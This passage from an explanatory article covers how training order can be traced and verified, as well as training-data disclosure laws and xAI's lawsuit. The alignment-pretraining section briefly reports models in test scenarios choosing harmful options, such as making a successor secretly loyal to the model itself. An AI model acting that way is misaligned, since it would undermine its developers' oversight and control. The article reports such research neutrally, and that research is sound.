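φ = ρ( log[μ(xᵢ)/μ₀(xᵢ)], tᵢ )

where μ is the company's model, μ₀ is the reference model, and tᵢ is the step at which the laboratory's model received sequence xᵢ. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation. For n sequences without ties, it is

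ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a sequence's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For example, suppose the laboratory's model received five sequences in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their likelihood ranks under the company's model are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, where 5 is the most likely. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five sequences, 8 would give a correlation of 0.8 or more. If the company's model is unrelated to the laboratory's run, the shuffle was equally likely to produce any of the 120 orders, so the p-value is 8/120, or 6.7%.

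That figure is exact, whatever the texts are and however predictable they are. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove the same for any statistic of this kind. The laboratory can shuffle its recorded order m more times and recalculate the statistic each time. If the company's model is independent, the value for the recorded order is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues use the known distribution of ρ instead of shuffling.

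The laboratory can offer this guarantee, which most membership tests lack, because it knows every order its shuffle could have produced. Canaries also rely on a random choice by the developer, but a developer who shuffles has already made one and doesn't need to add anything to the text. The laboratory must fix its record of the training order before it examines the company's model. Otherwise it could cheat by sorting the sequences by their likelihood under that model and calling the result its training order.

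### Results on forty-one fine-tuned models

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. A correlation of 0.02 or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time with 1,000 sequences, but about once in eight billion times with 100,000.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Four of the six were fine-tuned from the smallest Pythia model tested, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Three of those four had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so fine-tuning had in effect prevented detection by damaging the model.

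More pretraining does not necessarily erase the trace either. After its first pass through the data, one OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. Its likelihoods still correlated with the order of that first pass (p < 0.0001), although the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

The test also revealed an error in the Pythia documentation. EleutherAI had labelled one model of 2.8 billion parameters as trained on the deduplicated corpus. The model's likelihoods had no significant correlation with the order of that corpus, but they did correlate with the order of the full corpus (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). EleutherAI had almost certainly mislabelled the model, which researchers commonly use to study how models learn. Kuditipudi and colleagues could discover the error only because EleutherAI had kept both orders.

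### Working from text alone

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for cases where the laboratory has only text, such as posts from a social media account that it suspects of using its model.

The first test relies on models sometimes repeating phrases from their training data, more often from data used later in training. The laboratory counts how many eight-token phrases in each batch of its training run also occur in the suspect text, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The test needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million, the length of about 130 novels. After 43,000 more steps of pretraining, the median was 0.29 even with 19.2 million tokens.

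The second method needs far less text but more computing. The laboratory repeats the last part of training several times from a saved version of its model, using the same data in new random orders. If the suspect text is unusually probable under the original model compared with these retrained copies, it probably came from the original or a model derived from it. With models of 3 million parameters, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens, about the length of a long social media post. The method lost its power after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

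Few developers would retrain a large model several times for this purpose, but the Allen Institute for AI had already published three versions of each of two OLMo 2 models. The versions of each model differed only in how the last 50 billion tokens were shuffled. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value for the model with 7 billion parameters was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. These p-values are approximate, unlike those from the main test.

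### How this fits with the Pythia result

Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of training order in the same family of models in which Biderman and colleagues had found almost no effect, but the two tests measure different things. A correlation of 0.02 means that training order accounts for 0.04% of the variation in the rankings. A sequence counts as memorized only if the model gets 32 tokens in a row exactly right, and most sequences are nowhere near that threshold. If all the later sequences became very slightly more probable, hardly any would cross it, so the counts per batch could still match a Poisson distribution.

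The shift in likelihood is far too small to reveal when a model received any particular text. Detecting it requires averaging over thousands of sequences whose training order is already known, so a developer who discarded the order couldn't recover it from the model by this method.

Kuditipudi and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. For one OLMo model, the order of the second pass through the data was not available, so they had to use the order of the first, which leaves a weaker trace. They sampled 5 million sequences for the models in this family, compared with 1 million for other OLMo models. They suggest that developers who are reluctant to reveal their data disclose the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

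A known order is also useful for experiments. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training with the same data in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. On a test of stereotypes about occupations, the retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices at every size. Because everything else was the same, the researchers could attribute the difference to the pronouns.

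### A sense of recency in the activations

The order of larger groups of examples leaves a stronger trace. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so the model could not connect the person with anything it had learned before. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on each group five times before starting the next.

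Then they asked the model about the strings and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. When they averaged the activations for each group and plotted the averages in a suitable plane, the six points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. A probe, here a simple linear classifier, could tell people in the first group from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy. They tested the probe on people they had not used to train it, so its accuracy did not come from memorizing which string belonged to which group.

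They next trained the model on all six groups mixed together for 30 more passes. Accuracy fell to about 63%. It is surprising that it stayed above the 50% expected from guessing, because nothing in the mixed training rewarded the model for keeping the groups apart. They also ruled out several simple explanations, such as the model being more confident about recent names.

Someone who has lost a training log might hope to reconstruct it from these activations. There are several obstacles:

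- **The probe needs a log first.** The researchers trained it on thousands of people whose group they already knew.
- **The signal changes with later training.** When they repeated one group at the end, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, and sometimes the groups in between swapped places. Going through a group 15 times instead of five also made it look more recent.
- **It hardly works for single examples.** In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both of two stages, but with different questions. A probe could tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not tell at all.

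The signal was weakest when the data were mixed from the start, as pretraining data usually are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a probe might reveal something about pretraining order, but they have tested only fine-tuning on artificial data. For the home-repair corpus, a probe might at best suggest that the model had learned about fence posts fairly recently, whereas the run log records the exact steps.

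### Saving the best text for last

So far the order within the main phase has been random. Developers also decide which kinds of data to use early and late, as with Olmo 3's midtraining. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, tested how much such choices matter by training models on the same web text in different orders. They reused the quality scores that developers already calculate for filtering. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for a model with 160 million parameters and a billion tokens of text:

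| Order of the same data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 37.09 |
| Worst tenth last | 36.93 |
| Best tenth last | 37.53 |
| Steadily from worst to best | 37.61 |
| Worst tenth first, best tenth last | 38.28 |
| Rising in a zigzag, with local shuffling | 38.78 |

When training ran strictly from the worst text to the best, the model's predictions of the lowest-scoring text improved at first, then got worse in the second half as it forgot that kind of text. The zigzag order avoids some of this by returning to earlier material. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, scored 50.11% with the zigzag order and 47.72% with a random one. That is a useful gain from only sorting the data, although the researchers did not report how much results at this larger scale vary from run to run.

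*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on text in random order with others trained on text in order of linguistic difficulty. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the gap was narrower in larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source appeared, so the experiment could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of source order. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, saw a benefit at every size they tried, but they measured benchmark scores rather than stability, and none of their models was large by current standards.

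The benefit of saving good text for last also depends on the learning rate. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and loss falls unusually fast while they do. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), lowering it only during the last 10% of training, rather than gradually throughout, made a set of mathematical text about 28 times as data-efficient. Somebody trying to explain a model's skill at mathematics would therefore need a record of how the learning rate changed, as well as a note that the mathematics came last.

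High-quality data can help most when it comes well before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each part of its training data and plots the results as a curve, in the order the model received the data. If the developer lowers the learning rate in sudden steps, the curve can be lowest for data from well before the end. In runs that placed the same high-quality text in different tenths of training, the model did best when the text came where the curve was lowest. Plotting the curve requires knowing the training order.

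This could also weaken the test of descent. The test checks whether likelihood rises with training step, so it would probably miss more descendants of a model whose curve turns back up before the end, although it would not wrongly flag more unrelated models. Sorting the data by quality is a worse problem, because likelihood may then correlate with order even in an unrelated model. The p-value would still be exact if the laboratory compared sequences only within stretches of data it had shuffled at random.

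### When to introduce examples of good behaviour

Order can affect a model's behaviour as well as its skills. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, and added them to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. One model received them throughout training, another only in the last 9%, and a third only in the last 1%. They then gave the models invented scenarios with a good and a bad action to choose between, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself.

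Before any fine-tuning, documents that came later in training changed the models' choices more. Timing mattered less after the researchers fine-tuned the models into assistants. The model that received the documents throughout training chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only at the end. The first model received about ten times as many of these documents, so the comparison does not isolate timing. The researchers also had the budget for only one run of each kind, and a difference of two points could easily be noise.

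In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they added safety material, such as refusals and rewritten versions of harmful pages. Until then, the models saw only harmless text. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when this material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through. Some of the material also carried a tag marking harmful text, which one generation method uses to discard risky continuations. That method worked best when the tagged material was present from the beginning. Starting earlier also increased the total amount of safety material, but larger amounts did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had its own effect.

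Late data may therefore have the strongest immediate effect, while earlier data may have a more lasting one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites other recent work in which early exposure made what a model had learned more resistant to later fine-tuning. The evidence is still too limited to support a general rule, but two models trained on the same data can behave differently if they received it in a different order.

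### Which orders are worth keeping

The most important parts of training order to record are the sequence of phases and the learning rate at each step. Both affect what the model can do, and they would fit on a few pages. Magnusson and colleagues recommend comparing unfinished models that have completed the same proportion of their planned steps, because models improve as the learning rate drops. This requires knowing the schedule for each run.

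None of these experiments suggests that one random sequence within a phase makes a noticeably better model than another. The exact sequence is still worth keeping as evidence, because a developer can use it to trace a model's descendants, find a mislabelled model or repeat part of a run with one change. The test of descent works because the sequence is random, whereas archivists value a file's original order because somebody chose it.

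Assembly order matters for a simpler reason. It determines which text reaches the model. For example, one team kept the article that another lost by running the same two steps in the opposite order.

Source order is the hardest of the three orders to justify by its effect on the model, because shuffling separates most documents from their neighbours before training starts. But people need it to interpret documents such as Ana's post, and no test on the finished model would recover the question she was answering. It is also the only order that a developer can't regenerate from saved files, code and logs if nobody recorded it during collection. Developers who expect questions about the people and documents behind the data should therefore record it, though an engineer who cares only about the model's performance could reasonably skip it.

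## Whether records can be checked and whether developers will publish them

EleutherAI's list of training sequences exposed a mislabelled model because EleutherAI had published the list and outsiders had reason to trust it. A laboratory that trained on pirated books could leave them off its list, or keep an accurate list and not publish it. In either case, a novelist trying to find out whether the laboratory used her books would have to test the finished model.

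### Commitments

The easiest protection is a dated checksum, a short code computed from a file. If the code comes from a cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. A team that publishes the code for its file list today therefore can't quietly replace the list next year. Cryptographers call the published code a commitment because it ties the team to the list without revealing it.

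One code can cover many files if the team arranges them in a Merkle tree. Suppose the home-repair team has four files: the forum export, the web crawl, the novels and the run log.

1. It hashes each file, which gives the codes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins h₁ to h₂ and hashes the result to get h₁₂. It does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. It joins h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hashes them to get a single code, the root, which it sends to a public registry that dates it.

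To show later that the forum export was in the record, the team hands over the export along with h₂ and h₃₄. Anyone can then recompute the root without seeing the crawl or the novels. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, the same kind of proof takes 34 codes, or about a kilobyte.

A hash tree's registered root can show that nobody altered the record after a certain date, but not that the record was complete. The root would be just as valid if the team had left its pirated novels out of the tree. The team could also register two different lists and later reveal whichever suited it, so an auditor has to ask for every commitment the team made. Searching for a book's hash can't prove that the book is absent, because one extra space in a pirated copy changes the hash. Signing a record, as Sourcelume's software does, adds evidence of who issued it but doesn't solve these problems. The tree also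 doesn't show that the model was trained on the listed files.

### Checking the data against saved checkpoints

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers give an auditor a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data in training order, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints.

The most direct check is to repeat part of the run. The auditor loads one checkpoint, Wᵢ₋₁, trains it on the data that supposedly came next, and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the developer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ. Rounding keeps the two from matching exactly, so the auditor accepts the segment if

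‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is a tolerance. For example, if both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%.

Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor can repeat only a few. If a developer falsified 10 segments out of 100, repeating five at random would catch at least one of them about 42% of the time. If it falsified only one, the chance of catching it would be 5%.

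Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test that can cover every segment. It measures how well a checkpoint W has memorized a text d:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In their experiments, this was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text, and then faded. Invented checkpoints, and ones made by averaging two real ones, did not show the peak in the right place.

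The same measure gives a rough upper limit on how much of the claimed text a developer skipped. The auditor measures how much memorization of each held-out text rose over the segment, then finds the level that the lowest 10% fall below. If the developer skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the segment's texts should also fall below that level. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

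A cleverer cheat would start from the finished model and work backwards, inventing or reordering texts until training on them led to the same weights. To block this, Choi and colleagues make the training order depend on the data. The random seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins codes together, and r is a number that the developer picks. Changing a single letter in one document changes the whole order, so a forger cannot choose the order in which the fake texts would have to appear. A run in phases, like Olmo 3's, can use a new seed for each phase. But the developer has to set this up before training, and nobody can add it to an existing model.

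Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and confirmed the memorization effect in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. With a sample of 1% of the texts, the new tests added 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting any repeated segments. The tests detected a transcript that joined two different runs, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier text. They also detected segments in which 5% of the claimed text was missing.

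Undeclared data are much harder to find, because an auditor can't measure how well a model has memorized a text they don't know about. When the researchers secretly added code from GitHub equal to 5% of one segment, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had changed suspiciously much during that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the difference. The researchers concede that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. A 150,000-token novel, for example, would make up about 0.03% of one segment in the GPT-2 experiment. The protection against forged data also fails for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

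In 2025 Gensyn, the company behind OPEN-1B, described a system called Verde that addresses the rounding problem. It fixes the order of additions inside each calculation, so that correctly executed runs on different hardware give results identical to the last bit. If two parties repeat a run and disagree, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where their results differ, then finds the first differing operation within that step and recomputes only that operation. For a run of a million steps, 20 comparisons are enough to find the step. This weakens the claim by Cesarano and Monperrus that reruns can't check a model, at least for developers who adopt such software from the start, though someone still has to pay for the second run.

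### Proving a fine-tuning run without showing the data

All these checks require someone to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer's software expresses the training as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step followed the rules. It then produces a short file that would be practically impossible to make if any equation failed.

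Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built such a system for LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a fixed model:

1. Before training, the developer publishes codes for the starting model, the dataset and a manifest of the settings. The code for each example also covers its source, its licence and how the developer processed it.
2. At each step, the software proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the weights changed as the manifest prescribes.
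3. It folds the proofs for all the steps into one.
4. Anyone can check the final proof against the published codes.

On a server with two to four GPUs, proving one training step on sequences of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. Doubling the sequence length raised the rank 8 time to 40 seconds. One pass through 200,000 instruction-response pairs, at 64 per step, takes 3,125 steps, so a single server proving them one after another would need about 15 hours at rank 8. Checking the final proof took under a fifth of a second on a laptop. The simplified arithmetic that the proofs require made the model 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

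The computation needed to prove how a model was trained depends heavily on how many weights the developer trains, and Akgül and colleagues accept that proving full fine-tuning still takes a lot of it. Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving ordinary training, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image network with 10 million weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was trained on trillions of tokens.

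A valid proof also doesn't show that the data was labeled correctly. The system can prove that at most 5% of the examples were labeled medical, but if a developer labels a pirated novel "public domain", the proof will still be valid. The proof starts from a base model, whose own training data may be completely undocumented. And if the company offers the finished model only through a website, outsiders can't hash its weights to confirm that it is the model in the proof.

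### Reconstruction as an audit

So the strongest proofs still depend on whether the developer declared everything. Methods for working backwards from a model can help check this, and they work better for checking a record than for replacing one. Membership inference gives weak evidence about whether a model was trained on a single book, but an auditor with a full training transcript can combine thousands of weak signals and knows when each text should have affected the model. The memorization test relies on this, as did the discovery of the mislabelled Pythia model.

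Outsiders can also repeat substantial parts of a training run when a developer publishes enough material. Banaei and colleagues repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B to study membership tests, and the same materials would let someone audit that stage.

Reconstruction can show that a record is incomplete. If a model reproduces pages of a novel that is missing from the file list, or recognizes a random number hidden in the text of an unlisted newspaper, the developer has a discrepancy to explain. Finding no discrepancy is only weak evidence that the record is complete.

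Sometimes an omission is obvious without any test. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A checksum of that list would have shown only that the list had not changed, not whether it was complete.

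### Public summaries in the EU and California

Most developers publish nothing that an outsider could check in these ways. Two laws now require them to publish at least a summary.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that fail to comply.

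California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites, covering twelve topics. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that it also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune somebody else's model. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

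| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets, general descriptions of many others | Sources or owners |
| Websites | Top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, fewer for small companies | No list of sites |
| Size | Broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Rights | Measures to respect opt-outs from text mining | Whether the data include protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
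| Personal data | Whether the provider used data from its users | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Processing | Measures to remove illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated them | Whether the developer used them |
| Dates | Crawling period and latest collection | Collection period and first use in development |

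The EU's list of domains is the most useful item for outsiders. It will probably include a newspaper's site but not a small forum's. The size ranges are nearly useless, since a corpus of 2 billion tokens falls into the same range as Olmo 3's mix of almost 6 trillion.

Neither law requires a list of individual works. The home-repair team could comply with California's law by writing that it had used a forum, a web crawl and old novels, collected them in the spring, and removed short texts and duplicates to improve quality. Ana would not learn that the team had used her post, and nobody would learn about the missing arsenic warning. Orr's objection that documentation replaces the real decisions with a tidier account also applies to any purpose stated in such a summary. Of the three orders, the summary leaves out source order, and for training order it gives only the date the data was first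 used.

OpenAI's statement under the California law is general even by this standard. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the statement groups the data for all OpenAI's systems into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. Nearly any large AI company could publish the same list with a different date. The list gives a novelist no more reason than she already had to suspect that the "public material" includes her book.

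### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, asked the court to suspend enforcement on three grounds. The company argued that its information about datasets is a trade secret, so forced publication without compensation is an unconstitutional taking of property. It also argued that the law compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague about which datasets it covers and in how much detail.

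On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

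The free speech argument came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the reasoning. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. For commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but not a likelihood. He also thought the list of topics made the law clear enough, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

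xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it wants strict scrutiny, a much harder test for the state to pass. In its final brief it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still hadn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, and the duty to publish remains in force.

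California's two main arguments are in tension. A vaguer summary is less likely to reveal a secret, but it is harder to show that consumers benefit from it. Bernal left open whether they do, saying that further evidence might show high-level summaries to be of limited use. Statements like OpenAI's could help xAI on that question but weaken its claim that compliance gives away a "roadmap".

The ruling may matter more for other laws than for California's AB2013. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls that law modest on its face. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad decision for xAI could undo other transparency requirements, including future ones. A brief on the other side, summarized in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should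 apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

### What developers disclose without being forced

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though part of the fall may be due to new companies and changed questions. Training data remained one of the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95 and was the only company that gave outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data and also let auditors see the data. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place at 14.

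Japan has also relied on persuasion, since its code of August 2026 is not legally binding. IBM's score shows that a large company can choose to be open, but most of its competitors have not, although they could have done so for years.

### Why developers hold back

The trade secret argument has some force. xAI points out that developers spend heavily on finding good data that competitors are not using. The Olmo team trained many small models to find its mixture, which suggests that proportions are valuable too. The Allen Institute published its mixture anyway, but it is a non-profit and has less to lose. The argument is much weaker against naming broad types of source, and it is no reason to avoid keeping a detailed private record.

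Copyright is probably a stronger motive for withholding records than companies like to admit. The Pile went offline over Books3, which EleutherAI had openly described, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with similar files has good reason to publish as little as possible. It may also be tempted to record as little as possible, which would be worse because a court can only order a company to hand over records that exist.

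There are also incentives to publish records. A developer that licensed its data can defend itself with a credible record, whereas membership tests can't clear it. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* gives an example of the risk to customers: companies that use AI hiring tools can't assess their own legal exposure without some information about the training data. Researchers who support the California law add that secrecy can hide illegal material, personal information and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination occurs when a model is trained on questions later used to test it, which inflates its scores.

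Privacy is the best reason not to publish a whole corpus, since that would spread people's names and addresses further. Developers may also have to delete data after publishing a record of it. If Ana asks the home-repair team to remove her post, the team can delete the text and keep its code in the Merkle tree, so the published root stays valid. But somebody could work out a short text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches the code. The team should therefore add a random string to each text before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text. An auditor who later repeats the segment won't have Ana's post, but its absence would probably change the result too little to exceed the tolerance.

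### Confidential access

A developer with any of these reasons could still show the full record to somebody who has promised to keep it secret. Choi and colleagues suggest running their tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the auditor only hashes in advance, then load the data and weights onto the cluster for the check.

Less elaborate versions already exist. The EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they obtained and selected their data, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation goes well beyond the public summary. Courts can also arrange access. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the authors' side inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access.

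Giving an auditor confidential access answers most of the trade secret objection, but the public then has to trust the auditor as well as the developer. It helps the novelist only if the auditor may answer questions from people like her. An auditor who could search the full text and was allowed to answer yes or no would help her more than either law's summary. A "yes" would settle the matter, but a "no" would cover only the files that the laboratory had handed over.
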